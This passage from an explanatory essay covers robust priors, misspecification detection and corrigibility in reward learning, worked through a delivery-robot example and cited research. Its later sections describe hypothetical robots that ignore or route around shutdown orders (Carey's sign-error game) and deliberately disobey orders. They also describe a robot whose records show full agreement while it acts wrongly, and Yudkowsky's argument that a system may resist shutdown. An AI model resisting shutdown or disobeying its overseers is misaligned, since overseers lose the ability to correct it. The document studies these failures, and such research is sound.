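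This caution can be an advantage. In a clinical trial that Walley analyses, all eleven patients on a new treatment recovered and the single patient on the old treatment did not. A uniform prior gives a 1.1% probability that the old treatment is at least as good, which is a strong conclusion to draw when only one patient received it. With ε = 10/19, that probability ranges from 0.04% to 46.6%.

In both examples the base prior gives every value some probability. The delivery robot's base prior does not, so the lower end for A does not move with the data, however small ε is. Narrowing or widening the class cannot fix this, but it helps if every prior in the class gives A at least some minimum positive probability. A base prior with 1% on θ = 2 ensures this when ε = 0.1, because every prior in the class then gives θ = 2 at least 0.9%. With this base prior, the lower end for A is 0.98 after 80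 answers, 56 of them "careful".

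## How should the prior be hedged, and what does each hedge cost?

Giving θ = 2 a probability of 1% lets the delivery robot recover, but a designer who knew to protect that value could just program it in. A useful hedge has to guard against errors that nobody can identify in advance. It should give the true reward function some probability, reduce the robot's performance only slightly if the demonstrations were right, and let the robot recover quickly if they were wrong.

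### Mixing in a broad component

The simplest hedge is a mixture prior:

prior = (1 − ε)·b⁰ + ε·u

Here b⁰ is the demonstration-derived prior and u is a broad distribution over the hypothesis space. Medical statisticians use the same formula, which they call a robust mixture prior, when they borrow results from earlier trials. According to *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025), its purpose is to guard against conflict between the old information and the new data.

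Suppose ε = 0.1 and u is spread evenly over ten values of θ from 0 to 4.5. The values 0 and 0.5 then have a probability of 46% each, and θ = 2 has 1%. As before, θ = 2 becomes as probable as θ = 0.5 after about 15 answers. But the robot switches to the careful route after only about eight answers, because the other values near 2 also gain probability.

If the demonstrations were right, the hedge makes the robot's predictions at most slightly worse. The mixture gives any sequence of answers at least 1 − ε times the probability that b⁰ gives it, so over the robot's whole lifetime its predictions can be worse than those of b⁰ by at most −ln(1 − ε) = 0.105 nats in total. That is less than half of the 0.257 nats that one answer is worth on average.

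The answers also adjust the balance between the two components. If f_b and f_u are the average likelihoods of the answers under b⁰ and u, Bayes' rule changes the broad component's share to

ε·f_u / (ε·f_u + (1 − ε)·f_b)

*Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that this share approaches 1 when the new data strongly contradict the old. For the delivery robot, it rises from 10% to 79% after 20 answers, of which 14 are "careful", and to 99.5% after 40 answers in the same proportion. If the user had picked the careful route in 3 of 10 answers, roughly as b⁰ predicts, the share would have fallen to 3%.

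A component that is too broad works badly. Suppose the designer spreads u over 1,000 values of θ, from 0 to 499.5. Almost all of them predict the answers badly, which lowers f_u. After the same 20 answers, the broad component's share falls to 4%, even though the answers contradict b⁰, and θ = 2 needs about 33 answers to draw level. *Information borrowing in Bayesian clinical trials* (2024) warns that a very dispersed component looks harmless but leaves a high posterior weight on the informative one. Designers should therefore choose ε and the width of u together. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (2025) recommends giving a wider component a larger share for the same degree of trust in the old data.

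The number of features matters more than ε. If u is uniform over the unit ball in k dimensions, a ball of radius 0.1 around the true weights has probability 10^(−k) under u, provided that it lies entirely inside the unit ball. The table shows how many answers it takes for this region to become as probable as a single wrong reward function, if each answer still provides 0.257 nats.

| ε | Largest possible cost, in nats | One unknown, ten values | Four features | Twenty features |
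|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 24 | 54 | 197 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 15 | 45 | 188 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 7 | 38 | 182 |

In the last two columns, the wrong reward function's starting probability is set to 1, which adds at most three answers. Each extra feature requires about nine more answers, whatever the value of ε. The real number is probably higher, because one comparison rarely reveals much about twenty weights at once.

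Priors with flat tails hedge in a similar way without a separate component, and Berger lists them among the inherently robust procedures. With the normal approximation to the robot's prior (mean 0.25, standard deviation 0.25), it takes about 69 answers before θ = 2 is as plausible as θ = 0.25. With a Cauchy prior that has the same centre and a scale of 0.25, it takes about 11. The Cauchy density is at least about two thirds of the normal density everywhere, so by the same argument as before, the Cauchy prior loses at most 0.42 nats relative to the normal.

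### Trusting the demonstrations less

A designer can also weaken the demonstrations by raising their likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

b⁰(w) ∝ P(w) · P(demonstrations | w)^η

Statisticians call this tempering, or generalised Bayesian inference, and call η the learning rate. Setting η = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, and η = 0 gives the prior from before the demonstrations. A power prior is a distribution built this way from older data and used as the prior for newer data.

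Tempering is the same as multiplying β^D by η in DemPref's shortened update, and nearly the same with the full Boltzmann formula. Ten demonstrations of the fast route favour θ = 0.5 over θ = 2 by 8.4 nats. Setting η = 0.1 reduces this to 0.84 nats, and setting β^D = 0.1 reduces it to 0.76. The robot then needs about three answers instead of 33 to make up the difference. If the ten demonstrations all repeat one lapse of attention, η = 0.1 is exactly the right correction, because it counts them as one. Discarding nine would have the same effect here, but if the demonstrations differ, discarding some also loses any information that only they contained.

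Tempering discards a lot of useful evidence if the demonstrations were sound. When an attentive user chooses between the same two routes ten times, those choices carry as much evidence as ten answers, and tempering with η = 0.1 discards nine answers' worth. A mixture with ε = 0.1 loses less than half an answer's worth. Tempering also weakens the evidence about every feature equally, including those that the user demonstrated well.

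Tempering cannot restore support either, because no value of η will add θ = 2 to the robot's list of candidates. It raises probabilities that overconfidence has made too small, so it helps only if the robot draws its candidates from the tempered distribution.

A fixed η also stops working as demonstrations accumulate. A hundred repetitions of the user's lapse at η = 0.1 are as misleading as ten at η = 1. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) cites a general result that, with enough data, predictions under a bounded η converge to those of the single best-fitting parameter value. To prevent this, η has to shrink as the number of correlated demonstrations grows.

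*Semi-Modular Inference* (2020) argues that the learning rate η corrects Bayesian inference, so it should be chosen by an outside criterion, such as prediction error on test data. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes algorithm learns η from the data, and in their misspecified regressions it tended to pick small values. But *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (2024) warns that the model may not learn enough if η is too small. In reward learning, the first few preference answers could serve as the test data. If 14 of the first 20 are "careful", the η that predicts them best is zero, because the demonstrations pointed the wrong way. The designer would then need new answers for the update itself, to avoid using the same ones twice.

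### Flattening only the suspect directions

If the designer knows which features the person neglected, they can weaken the prior on those features alone. The rebuilt prior of Merker and colleagues does this by setting the mean and precision to zero for the neglected features, which restores support along those directions, up to the edge of the unit ball. This also avoids most of the penalty for extra dimensions. If a robot has twenty features and the person neglected two, the answers have to pick out the true weights from a two-dimensional region. That takes about 18 answers instead of 188, by the same calculation as in the table.

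The hedge is only as good as the diagnosis. Merker and colleagues make the diagnosis before the first query and do not update it as answers arrive, which they leave to future work.

To limit the damage from a wrong diagnosis, the designer could use a mixture instead of replacing the prior, with 90% of the weight on b⁰ and 10% on the flattened version. A false alarm would then increase the loss by at most 0.105 nats, and recovery would take about 27 answers if the two flagged features were the right ones. Spreading a further small share of the weight over the whole ball would cover neglected features that the diagnosis missed, but recovery would be slow in that case.

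### Adding features

None of these methods helps if the true reward function depends on something the robot cannot represent. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, let a person teach the robot a new feature directly. When someone pushes the robot's arm in a way that its current features explain poorly, the robot asks for "feature traces". To teach distance from a laptop, for example, the person starts with the arm above the laptop and moves it steadily away. The feature should fall along the whole path, so each pair of states in the trace provides a comparison, and a trace of 31 states provides 465. A neural network φ learns from these pairs through the Bradley–Terry model, with the feature's value in place of the reward. A second term in the training objective encourages all traces to start at the same high value and end at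 the same low one. The robot then adds φ to its features with an initial weight of zero and updates the weights using the push that prompted the request.

Bobu and colleagues tested this on a robot arm in three tasks, with one feature missing from each. With up to ten traces or demonstrations, the learned reward was closer to the true one than the reward a neural network learned from demonstrations. Twelve people with technical backgrounds then taught features in a simulator. Their features were noisier, but still gave better rewards than the network when only one feature was missing. When the robot had to build the whole reward from features these users had taught, the advantage was no longer reliable. Bobu and colleagues warn that a wrong feature may make learning worse, and that a feature such as "comfort" may be too abstract to teach this way.

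Their method can safely start the new weight at zero because it keeps a single estimate and can change it later. A Bayesian robot would need to spread its prior over a range of values for the new weight, since a prior that put all its probability on zero would exclude every reward function that uses the feature.

The robot may also be unable to learn the new weight from old answers alone. Suppose the user who dislikes noise teaches the delivery robot what noise is. In all the earlier questions, each extra unit of distance came with one unit less noise, so the answers show only that the two weights add up to 3.5. The true weights, 2 for distance and 1.5 for quiet, fit those answers exactly as well as 3.5 and 0 do. To tell them apart, the robot has to ask about a route on which distance and noise vary separately. If it offers one more unit of distance for three units of speed at the same noise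 level, each answer provides an average of 0.257 nats of evidence for the true weights over 3.5 and 0.

A designer might list every feature that could matter, perhaps with suggestions from a language model. This restores support for more reward functions but slows recovery. Adding sixteen irrelevant features to four relevant ones raises the number of answers in the table from 45 to 188, unless the prior favours small weights for most of the features.

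Another option is to drop the features and learn the reward with a flexible model. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) compared such a model with two feature-based methods. With all the features known, both feature-based methods beat it in one of the three tasks, the one involving a cup. With one feature missing, the flexible model matched or beat both methods. With no features given, it did best in all three tasks.

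### When full support is not enough

Even a broad prior may not ensure that the posterior converges to the truth when the model is flexible. Doob's theorem (1949) guarantees this convergence for every possible truth outside a set to which the prior gives zero probability. But *The semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorem for models with symmetric error* (2015) points out that this set may be too large to ignore when the hypothesis space is infinite-dimensional.

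Persi Diaconis and David Freedman published the best-known examples of such failures in 1986. In one, a statistician estimates the centre of a symmetric distribution whose shape is also unknown. The prior over shapes uses a Dirichlet process, a standard way to put probability on distributions. This prior has full support, meaning that every neighbourhood of every symmetric shape has positive probability. Yet for some true shapes, the posterior does not converge to the true centre.

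*A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (Linero, 2026) gives an example that is easier to follow. An analyst wants to learn an unknown continuous distribution P₀ and has a first guess H. A Dirichlet process prior gives that guess the weight of α observations. The analyst doesn't know how much to trust H, so they put a prior on α too.

The trouble is that every distribution drawn from a Dirichlet process is discrete, so the model expects some observations to be exactly equal. Continuous data never contain such ties. Under the model, a large α makes ties rarer, so their absence counts as evidence for a large α and thus for trusting H. As the data grow, so does the apparent evidence for the guess, and the outcome depends on the tail of the prior on α:

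- **Half-normal tail:** the posterior converges to the truth.
- **Exponential tail:** it converges to a blend of P₀ and H. With a rate of 1, the blend is about 68% truth and 32% guess.
- **Half-Cauchy tail:** it converges to H, as if the data had taught the analyst nothing.

Linero found this mistake while reviewing someone else's work. An analyst can easily make it, because a heavy-tailed prior on α seems like an honest way to express ignorance.

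A stricter condition than full support rules out such failures. Lorraine Schwartz proved in the 1960s that the posterior converges to the true distribution, in the sense that its probabilities for ordinary events become right, if

P(KL(truth ‖ candidate) < δ) > 0 for every δ > 0

Linero's prior fails this test because no discrete distribution is close to a continuous one in KL divergence. A robot's prior over the weights of a few bounded features passes if it covers the neighbourhood of the true weights, because the Bradley–Terry probabilities vary smoothly with the weights and never reach 0 or 1.

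Even in infinite dimensions, the posterior rarely fails to converge to the truth if Schwartz's condition holds. Bariletto and Walker (2025), in *On A Necessary Condition For Posterior Inconsistency*, study a stronger kind of convergence, in which the estimated density itself must approach the true one. They know of only one example where this convergence fails under Schwartz's condition. It fails there for a single true density, and the prior seems designed for that density. They prove that, in a broad class of models, such failures require a prior that encodes implausibly precise knowledge of the true density.

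Diaconis and Freedman also studied yes-or-no data, which preference answers resemble. *Nonparametric Bayesian Classification* suggests that with their kind of prior, the posterior may fail to converge on the truth only when every answer is a fair coin toss, as it would be for a user with no preferences at all. Putting a lump of prior probability on that case is the obvious repair, but it can destroy convergence for other truths, as Diaconis and Freedman show with an example. A designer using a flexible reward model therefore cannot assume that adding a component to the prior is safe.

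### Acting cautiously

A designer can leave the prior alone and change how the robot chooses its actions. The Γ-minimax rule, which Herbert Robbins proposed in 1951, considers a whole class Γ of priors and minimises the worst average loss:

choose the rule d that minimises max over π in Γ of r(d, π)

where r(d, π) is the expected loss of d under the prior π. As *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) explains, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian choice if Γ contains one prior, and to pure worst-case choice if it contains all of them.

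The result depends heavily on how loss is defined. Suppose the fast route has reward 1, the careful route has reward θ, and Γ is the contamination class with ε = 0.1 around the robot's original prior. If the loss is the negative of the reward, the cautious robot keeps making the same mistake and takes the fast route forever, because it judges the careful route by the most pessimistic prior in Γ. That class includes the original prior, under which the careful route's expected reward never exceeds 0.5.

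If the loss is regret, the robot recovers. Suppose θ is at most 4.5. After 10 answers, 7 of them "careful", the worst-case expected regret is 0.78 for the fast route and 0.58 for the careful one, so the robot takes the careful route.

These figures come from applying the rule after the robot has the answers. A robot could instead choose a plan in advance, with a route for every possible set of answers. With a single prior, both approaches lead to the same choices, but *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) notes that with a class of priors they generally do not. A robot might ask a question because its plan depends on the answer, then depart from the plan after getting it.

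Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, avoid the class of priors and use a single distribution over reward functions. Their method, BROIL, picks the policy π that maximises

λ·E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ)·CVaR[ψ(π, R)]

The score ψ measures how well π does if the reward function is R. CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average score over the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. At λ = 1 the robot ignores risk, and at λ = 0 it considers only the worst cases.

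One test involved deciding when to replace machine parts in a factory, with uncertain costs for letting the machines age. At λ = 1 the policy never replaced anything. Lower values of λ led to more replacements, which greatly reduced the worst losses but slightly lowered average performance. Pure worst-case methods can be far too cautious. Brown and colleagues give the example of a robot that avoids an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it could be lava. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the λ-weighted method to continuous actions, using a reward distribution learned from preferences over demonstrated trajectories.

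BROIL can hedge only against reward functions that have some probability. The fast route is better under every hypothesis in the delivery robot's original prior, so the robot takes it whatever the value of λ. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not guarantee safety.

Even with a broad component in the prior, caution can favor the wrong policy. One version of BROIL scores a policy by how much it improves on the demonstrator, which is a poor hedge when the designer doubts the demonstrations. The delivery robot's demonstrator took the fast route, so the fast route always scores 0 and the careful one scores θ − 1. With the mixture prior and 20 answers, 14 of them "careful", the careful route scores 0.61 on average but −0.55 on average over the worst 5%. Any robot with λ below 0.47 therefore still takes the fast route, although a risk-neutral robot would have switched after about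 eight answers.

Scoring each route against the best one for each θ has the opposite effect. If the robot can only choose between the two routes, it takes the careful one before receiving any answers whenever λ is below 0.73. This caution protects the user with θ = 2 from the start, but it adds no evidence about θ. A user with θ = 0.5 loses half a unit of reward on every delivery until the robot has learned enough to switch routes.

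### The prior or the update rule?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell centres his approach to AI safety on uncertainty about people's preferences. In a 2019 book, he asks that every logically possible preference get some probability, however small. He favours a framework called the assistance game, in which a robot tries to maximise a reward function that only a person knows. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he reports a proof that such a robot is never worse for people than having no robot, under assumptions about "the support and bias of the robot's prior". The delivery robot's prior violates the assumption about support.

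Stuart Armstrong, a philosopher and AI safety researcher, thinks this emphasis is misplaced. In *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, he argues that a prior over human preferences is "of little use" because nearly the whole problem lies in how to update it. Every update needs a bridging law, his term for an assumption that links behaviour to preferences. If the law is wrong, almost any prior leads to a bad result. For example, a machine that assumes people know what they want and choose it with some noise could give someone heroin, observe that they ask for more, and conclude that they like heroin.

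The delivery robot can go wrong in the same way even with a uniform prior. Suppose a user has θ = 0.5 but wants to seem considerate, so they answer as if the careful route were worth 1.5 units more than it is. They pick "careful" 73% of the time, as often as an honest user with θ = 2. Using the Bradley–Terry model, the robot becomes certain that θ = 2 and takes a route that the user likes less.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that splitting the robot in an assistance game into a fixed estimator and an actor that can fool it makes the problem look worse than it is. He argued that a robot that plays the game optimally treats the true reward as fixed, so it would see no gain in manipulating the evidence, though it might still learn the wrong preferences and act on them. Armstrong replied that the robot would not regard giving people heroin as manipulation,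 since the bridging law makes it a legitimate way to satisfy them.

Shah's point concerns the robot's incentives and doesn't make the considerate user's answers any less misleading. Armstrong's remedy is a joint prior over reward functions and the ways people act on them. The robot could then consider both "θ = 2 and honest" and "θ = 0.5 and keen to seem considerate". This is an improvement, and the model of demonstrators' competence by Hao and colleagues is a simple case of it. But the two hypotheses predict identical answers to this question, so their relative odds stay as the prior set them. The prior therefore matters a great deal in this case, though it now covers people's biases as well as their preferences.

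*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, argues that behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from irrationality, even with a bias towards simple explanations. More answers of the same kind therefore cannot settle the matter, and some assumption about what counts as a mistake has to come from elsewhere. One possible source is people's judgements about when somebody else is being irrational, which often agree.

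For a robot with a few features, the two positions call for different repairs. Adding a broad component to the prior costs 0.105 nats and corrects a prior that was wrong about θ, as Russell's advice suggests. It doesn't correct a wrong model of the answers, and it can make the errors from that model larger because the robot can now infer values such as θ = 2.

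## Can a system notice that none of its hypotheses fit, and should it then defer to people?

Bayes' rule compares a robot's hypotheses with each other but doesn't check whether any of them fits the data well. After 20 answers, 14 of them "careful", the delivery robot with the original prior assigns 98% probability to θ = 0.5. A user with that value would pick "careful" only 38% of the time, so the robot already has evidence that its hypotheses may all be wrong. To use this evidence, it needs a measure of how badly its hypotheses fit and a safe response when the fit is poor.

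### Inferring how reliable the person is

When none of a robot's hypotheses explains what a person does, the person seems to act at random. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) and *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) use this as a test. The robot learns the person's reliability β together with the reward weights w. Doubling w has the same effect as doubling β in the Boltzmann formula, so the robot keeps every w at length one. If some w explains the demonstration well, the posterior favours that w with a high β. If none does, every w fits best with a β near zero. The robot flags a misfit when the most probable β is below a chosen threshold for every w.

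This test works for the delivery robot. The fast route is better under both θ = 0 and θ = 0.5, so with any positive β the model predicts that the user will pick "careful" less than half the time. The user picks it 73% of the time, so the best-fitting β is zero under both values. If the user had picked it 30% of the time, the best-fitting β would have been 0.8 for θ = 0 and 1.7 for θ = 0.5.

In the 2020 study, twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model had three features: efficiency of movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right reward with a high β from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, which the model had no feature for, the posterior spread over all the rewards at the lowest values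 of β.

A low β can also mean that the demonstration was poor. In one task, two people came too close to the laptop, and the most probable β fell from about 100 for one good demonstration to about 1 for all twelve combined. In another task, people had to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's feature rewarded lowering the cup at once, but most people lowered it gradually. One such demonstration did not clearly identify the reward, although the twelve together did.

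Physical corrections call for a faster method, because the robot has to respond while it is moving. Bobu and colleagues estimate β from how efficiently the person pushed:

β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, u\* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, and k is the number of dimensions of the push. If someone wants the cup lower and pushes straight down, u and u\* are nearly equal and β̂ is high. If someone pushes the arm sideways and it also drops a little, the robot's features can't account for most of the push, so β̂ is low. The lower the probability that its features explain the push, the less the robot updates.

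Twelve people tried both this method and a standard one that learned fully from every push, on four tasks. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β led to significantly lower regret (p = 0.001), and participants noticed less unintended learning. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did about equally well.

Ignoring a puzzling correction worked in that study because it left alone the features that people had not meant to change. The same response would preserve the delivery robot's mistake, because at β = 0 every reward function predicts the same answers, so the posterior equals the prior and the robot keeps taking the fast route. Bobu and colleagues also suggest that a robot could stop and ask for clarification, which makes more sense when the prior is in doubt.

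### Comparing predictions with answers

Statisticians often test a model with a posterior predictive check. The robot draws a value of θ from its posterior, simulates new answers to the same questions, and repeats this many times. It then calculates how often the simulated answers are at least as extreme as the real ones:

p = P(T(simulated answers) ≥ T(real answers) | real answers)

T can be any summary of the answers, such as the number of times the user picks "careful". For the delivery robot with the original prior, p is 3.5% after 7 "careful" answers out of 10 and 0.3% after 14 out of 20. If the user had picked "careful" 6 times out of 20, which is roughly what the prior predicts, p would have been about 60%.

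The result depends heavily on the choice of T. Suppose the user who is in a hurry on 60% of days always picks the route that suits the day. The robot considers every value of θ and asks about the two routes twice a day for ten days, six of them hurried. The user picks "careful" 8 times out of 20, which is almost exactly what θ = 0.6 predicts. But the two answers agree on all ten days, which has a probability of only 0.1% if θ = 0.6 and each answer is independent. The designer can therefore detect the missing variable by checking daily agreement, but not by checking the total. To choose daily agreement as T, the designer has to suspect that kind of error.

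The check also covers only the questions the robot has asked. It would not flag the user's answer about the detour, because θ = 0.5 predicted exactly that answer.

### Leaving room for "none of these"

A designer could reserve some prior probability for the possibility that every listed hypothesis is wrong. Philosophers of science call this a catch-all hypothesis. But applying Bayes' rule requires knowing how probable the answers are if the catch-all is true. In principle, this is an average over all the reward functions that nobody has thought of, and nobody can calculate it.

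The simplest substitute is a hypothesis that treats each answer as a fair coin toss. Suppose the delivery robot starts by giving this hypothesis a probability of 10% and splits the rest evenly between θ = 0 and θ = 0.5. The probability of the coin-toss hypothesis rises to 75% after 14 "careful" answers out of 20, and to 98% after 28 out of 40.

A catch-all also changes which questions are worth asking. The best way to find out that all the original hypotheses are wrong is to ask a question on which they agree, even though such a question is useless for choosing between them. Under the original prior, asking whether the user would take the long way round (10 more units of distance and 10 fewer units of speed) gains only 0.003 bits, because both hypotheses give a refusal a high probability. With 10% on the coin toss, the same question gains 0.17 bits. The real user would almost certainly accept,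 and that answer would raise the probability of the catch-all from 10% to 94%.

A coin toss is a weak alternative, though, because in the long run it can overtake a wrong reward function only if that function predicts the answers worse than chance. Under a more flexible catch-all, the user could pick "careful" with some fixed but unknown probability, with all values equally likely beforehand. After 14 of 20 answers, this version reaches 79%. But it has to learn a separate probability for every pair of routes, so if the robot never repeats a question, the flexible version gives each new answer a probability of one half and does no better than the coin toss.

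With continuous data such as trajectories, the designer must also choose how widely to spread the catch-all's probability. If the spread is very wide, each trajectory gets so little probability that the catch-all almost never becomes the most probable hypothesis. Bobu and colleagues assume that corrections the robot's features do not explain are normally distributed around the robot's current path. They also use examples of people correcting known and unknown features to learn which values of β̂ to expect in each case. This bases the catch-all's likelihood on evidence, but only about the kinds of misfit in the examples.

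Even a successful catch-all can't be used to choose a route, because it has no reward function. The robot can use it only to recognize when to stop relying on its existing hypotheses. The robot might then ask the person to teach it a new feature, or let the person choose the route.

### When a wrong reward fits well enough

All of these tests can miss a wrong reward function that fits reasonably well once the robot allows for human error. In another of the 2020 experiments, people again kept the cup away from their bodies, but from a different starting position. Some of their paths also stayed well clear of the laptop, and from these the robot wrongly concluded, with high confidence, that people cared about avoiding it. Other paths went the shortest way around the body and ignored the laptop, and for these the robot correctly reported low confidence. With all twelve demonstrations together,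 the robot was less confident than when people really were avoiding the laptop, but avoiding the laptop still looked like the best explanation.

The delivery robot's missing noise feature can be even harder to detect. Suppose the user has θ = 2 and would give up 1.5 units of speed to reduce noise by one unit. The careful route is one unit quieter than the fast route half the time and one unit louder the other half. The user picks the careful route 92% of the time when it is quieter and 38% when it is louder, or 65% overall. A robot that cannot measure noise infers θ = 1.62 and β = 1, and the user's choices are exactly as random as those values predict. The robot then always takes the careful route, even though the fast route is half a unit better whenever the careful one is louder.

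If the robot shows the same two recorded routes twice, with the noise unchanged, the answers will agree 69% of the time instead of the expected 55%. The gap would reach two standard errors after about 45 such repeats. If the careful route were always the quieter one, as in the earlier example, no number of repeats would help.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect it to get worse as the hypothesis space grows, since a more expressive model can by chance explain more of what people do. Each piece of input may fit some hypothesis even when no hypothesis fits all the input, so the robot needs a lot of varied input to detect the conflict.

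### Obeying first and testing the model

A robot that doubts its model could follow orders instead. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies what the robot would lose by doing this. A person orders the robot to take an action, and the robot uses the order as evidence about the person's reward function before deciding whether to comply. If the robot's model is correct and the person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that acts on what it has learned gets more reward on average than one that always obeys. It must sometimes disobey to gain this advantage, because a robot that always obeys also carries out the mistaken orders.

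In simulations with ten true features, a robot whose model left out some of them obeyed less often than it should have, and sometimes received less reward than a blindly obedient robot. A robot whose model included extra features obeyed more often than it would have with the right model, but still did better than the blindly obedient one.

In an example from Milli and colleagues, three actions have the feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No choice of weights makes the middle action strictly the best. If the person orders it because of a feature that the robot lacks, the robot can only interpret the order as a mistake, so it disobeys. Extra features make it easier to find weights that would justify an order.

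Their remedy, policy mixing, has the robot obey every order for an initial period and test its model in the meantime. For each of the first B orders oᵢ, it finds the weights that make that single order most likely and checks whether it would have complied:

share obeyed = (1/B) × (number of orders oᵢ that are best under the weights fitted to oᵢ alone)

With enough features, this share should be close to one, because for any single order there will usually be some weights that justify it. If the share falls below 1 − ε for some small ε, the robot concludes that it lacks features and keeps obeying. Otherwise, it starts to use its own judgement. In simulations with an initial period of ten orders, this rule improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them when no features were missing.

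The delivery robot with the original prior would fail the test, as it should, because it would take the fast route whatever the order and so comply with only about 27% of orders. If it then kept obeying, the user would lose 0.27 units per delivery from mistaken orders, instead of the full unit lost if the robot always took the fast route.

But the test checks each order separately. If the robot allows every value of θ and lacks only the noise feature, it can find a value that justifies any single order, so it passes. The conflict appears only when it tries to explain all the orders with one value.

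### Why an uncertain robot might accept correction

Policy mixing makes obedience a rule, but *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that a robot might defer without such a rule because it is uncertain about the reward. The robot in the paper can act at once, which is worth an unknown amount U to the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the robot off.

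If the person knows U and chooses rationally, they allow the action only when U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth the average of max(U, 0), which is at least as much as the robot can get from either of the other options. The advantage of waiting is

Δ = the smaller of E[U | U > 0]·P(U > 0) and E[−U | U < 0]·P(U < 0)

A robot expects to gain by asking a person before it acts whenever it thinks the action's value to that person could be either positive or negative. For example, suppose an assistant believes that a hotel booking is worth anything between −40 and 60 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18 on average, because the user approves only bookings with positive value, which happens 60% of the time, and the average value is then 30.

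This calculation assumes that the robot's belief about U matches the distribution U is drawn from, which isn't true of the delivery robot. Suppose the robot is about to take the fast route, and the user can switch it off and carry the parcel by the careful route instead. The fast route is worth U = 1 − θ more to the user than the careful one. The robot's original prior allows only U = 1 and U = 0.5, so it regards any attempt to stop it as a mistake. If it thinks the user never makes mistakes, it expects approval and is indifferent between asking and going ahead. If it thinks the user makes mistakes at the rate implied by β = 1, it expects 0.75 from going ahead and 0.52 from asking, so it goes ahead. The true value of U is −1, so the user would have been right to stop it.

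Giving θ = 2 a probability of 1% does not change this decision. The robot would defer to such a user only if that probability were above about 24%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is normal:

Δ = variance of U × (average slope of the person's response) − |mean of U| × P(the person overrules the robot)

The slope measures how strongly the chance of approval rises with U. Overconfidence reduces the variance, which weakens the robot's incentive to defer. They therefore warn that a robot will be hard to correct if it is too sure of its estimates and of little use if it is too uncertain. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that five statistics determine the robot's choice.

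### A robot with a sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses a small game to show how the off-switch argument fails when the robot's reward function contains a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an earlier name for the assistance game.) A parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. A safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky one gives 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The robot has the correct prior over θ and learns from the person's orders. But there is a 10% chance that a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus, and the robot does not know that this is possible.

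The faulty robot believes that the risky action earns 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes that action whatever the person says. In half of these cases θ is 1 and the person loses 50. This loss happens 5% of the time, so it contributes −2.5 to the average payoff. No other outcome earns more than 2, so the average is negative. Even if the person always gives the right orders, it is only about −1.05.

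Carey then adds a state in which the person can order the robot to shut down before the damage occurs. The faulty robot ignores the order because it expects a large reward from continuing. But if the designers force the robot to obey shutdown orders, the person can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it starts on the risky one. This strategy earns 1 in the 90% of games where the robot works and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9.

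The improvement disappears if the robot can reach its goal without entering the state where the shutdown order works. A faulty robot takes that route because it expects to lose reward if it gives the person a chance to stop it. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because then the working robot shuts down too and the game is worth nothing. A subtler fix gives the robot exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the shutdown state earns the robot slightly less than entering it, but fails if avoiding it earns even slightly more.

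Carey also objects that policy mixing can test only what the robot's model represents. Suppose the robot's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same. During the initial period, the person always orders the good one, and the robot's predictions look perfect. When the robot then starts to act for itself, it always performs the bad one. If the good action was to shut down, the robot will permanently ignore shutdown orders while its records show full agreement with the person.

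Carey therefore prefers a small, separately verified module that can override the rest of the system when someone orders a shutdown. It should work even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong. The designers would still have to ensure the robot has no incentive to remove or avoid the module, a problem that the last versions of the game leave unsolved.

### What happens when the robot has finished learning?

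Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Problem of fully updated deference* that uncertainty cannot give a system a lasting reason to defer to people. Suppose a system is unsure which of three goals is right and believes that people know. Letting people shut it down and pursue the right goal themselves may be better than pursuing a compromise between all three. But it would do better still to avoid shutdown, learn from people which goal is right, and then pursue that goal itself. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown even before it has learned anything.

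Designers cannot easily keep the system deferring to people by making the goal impossible to learn. The system defers only because it believes that people's behaviour reflects the right goal, and that belief also makes their behaviour useful evidence about the goal. If some uncertainty remains that no evidence could resolve, the system acts on the average of the remaining possibilities, as if that average were a single fixed goal.

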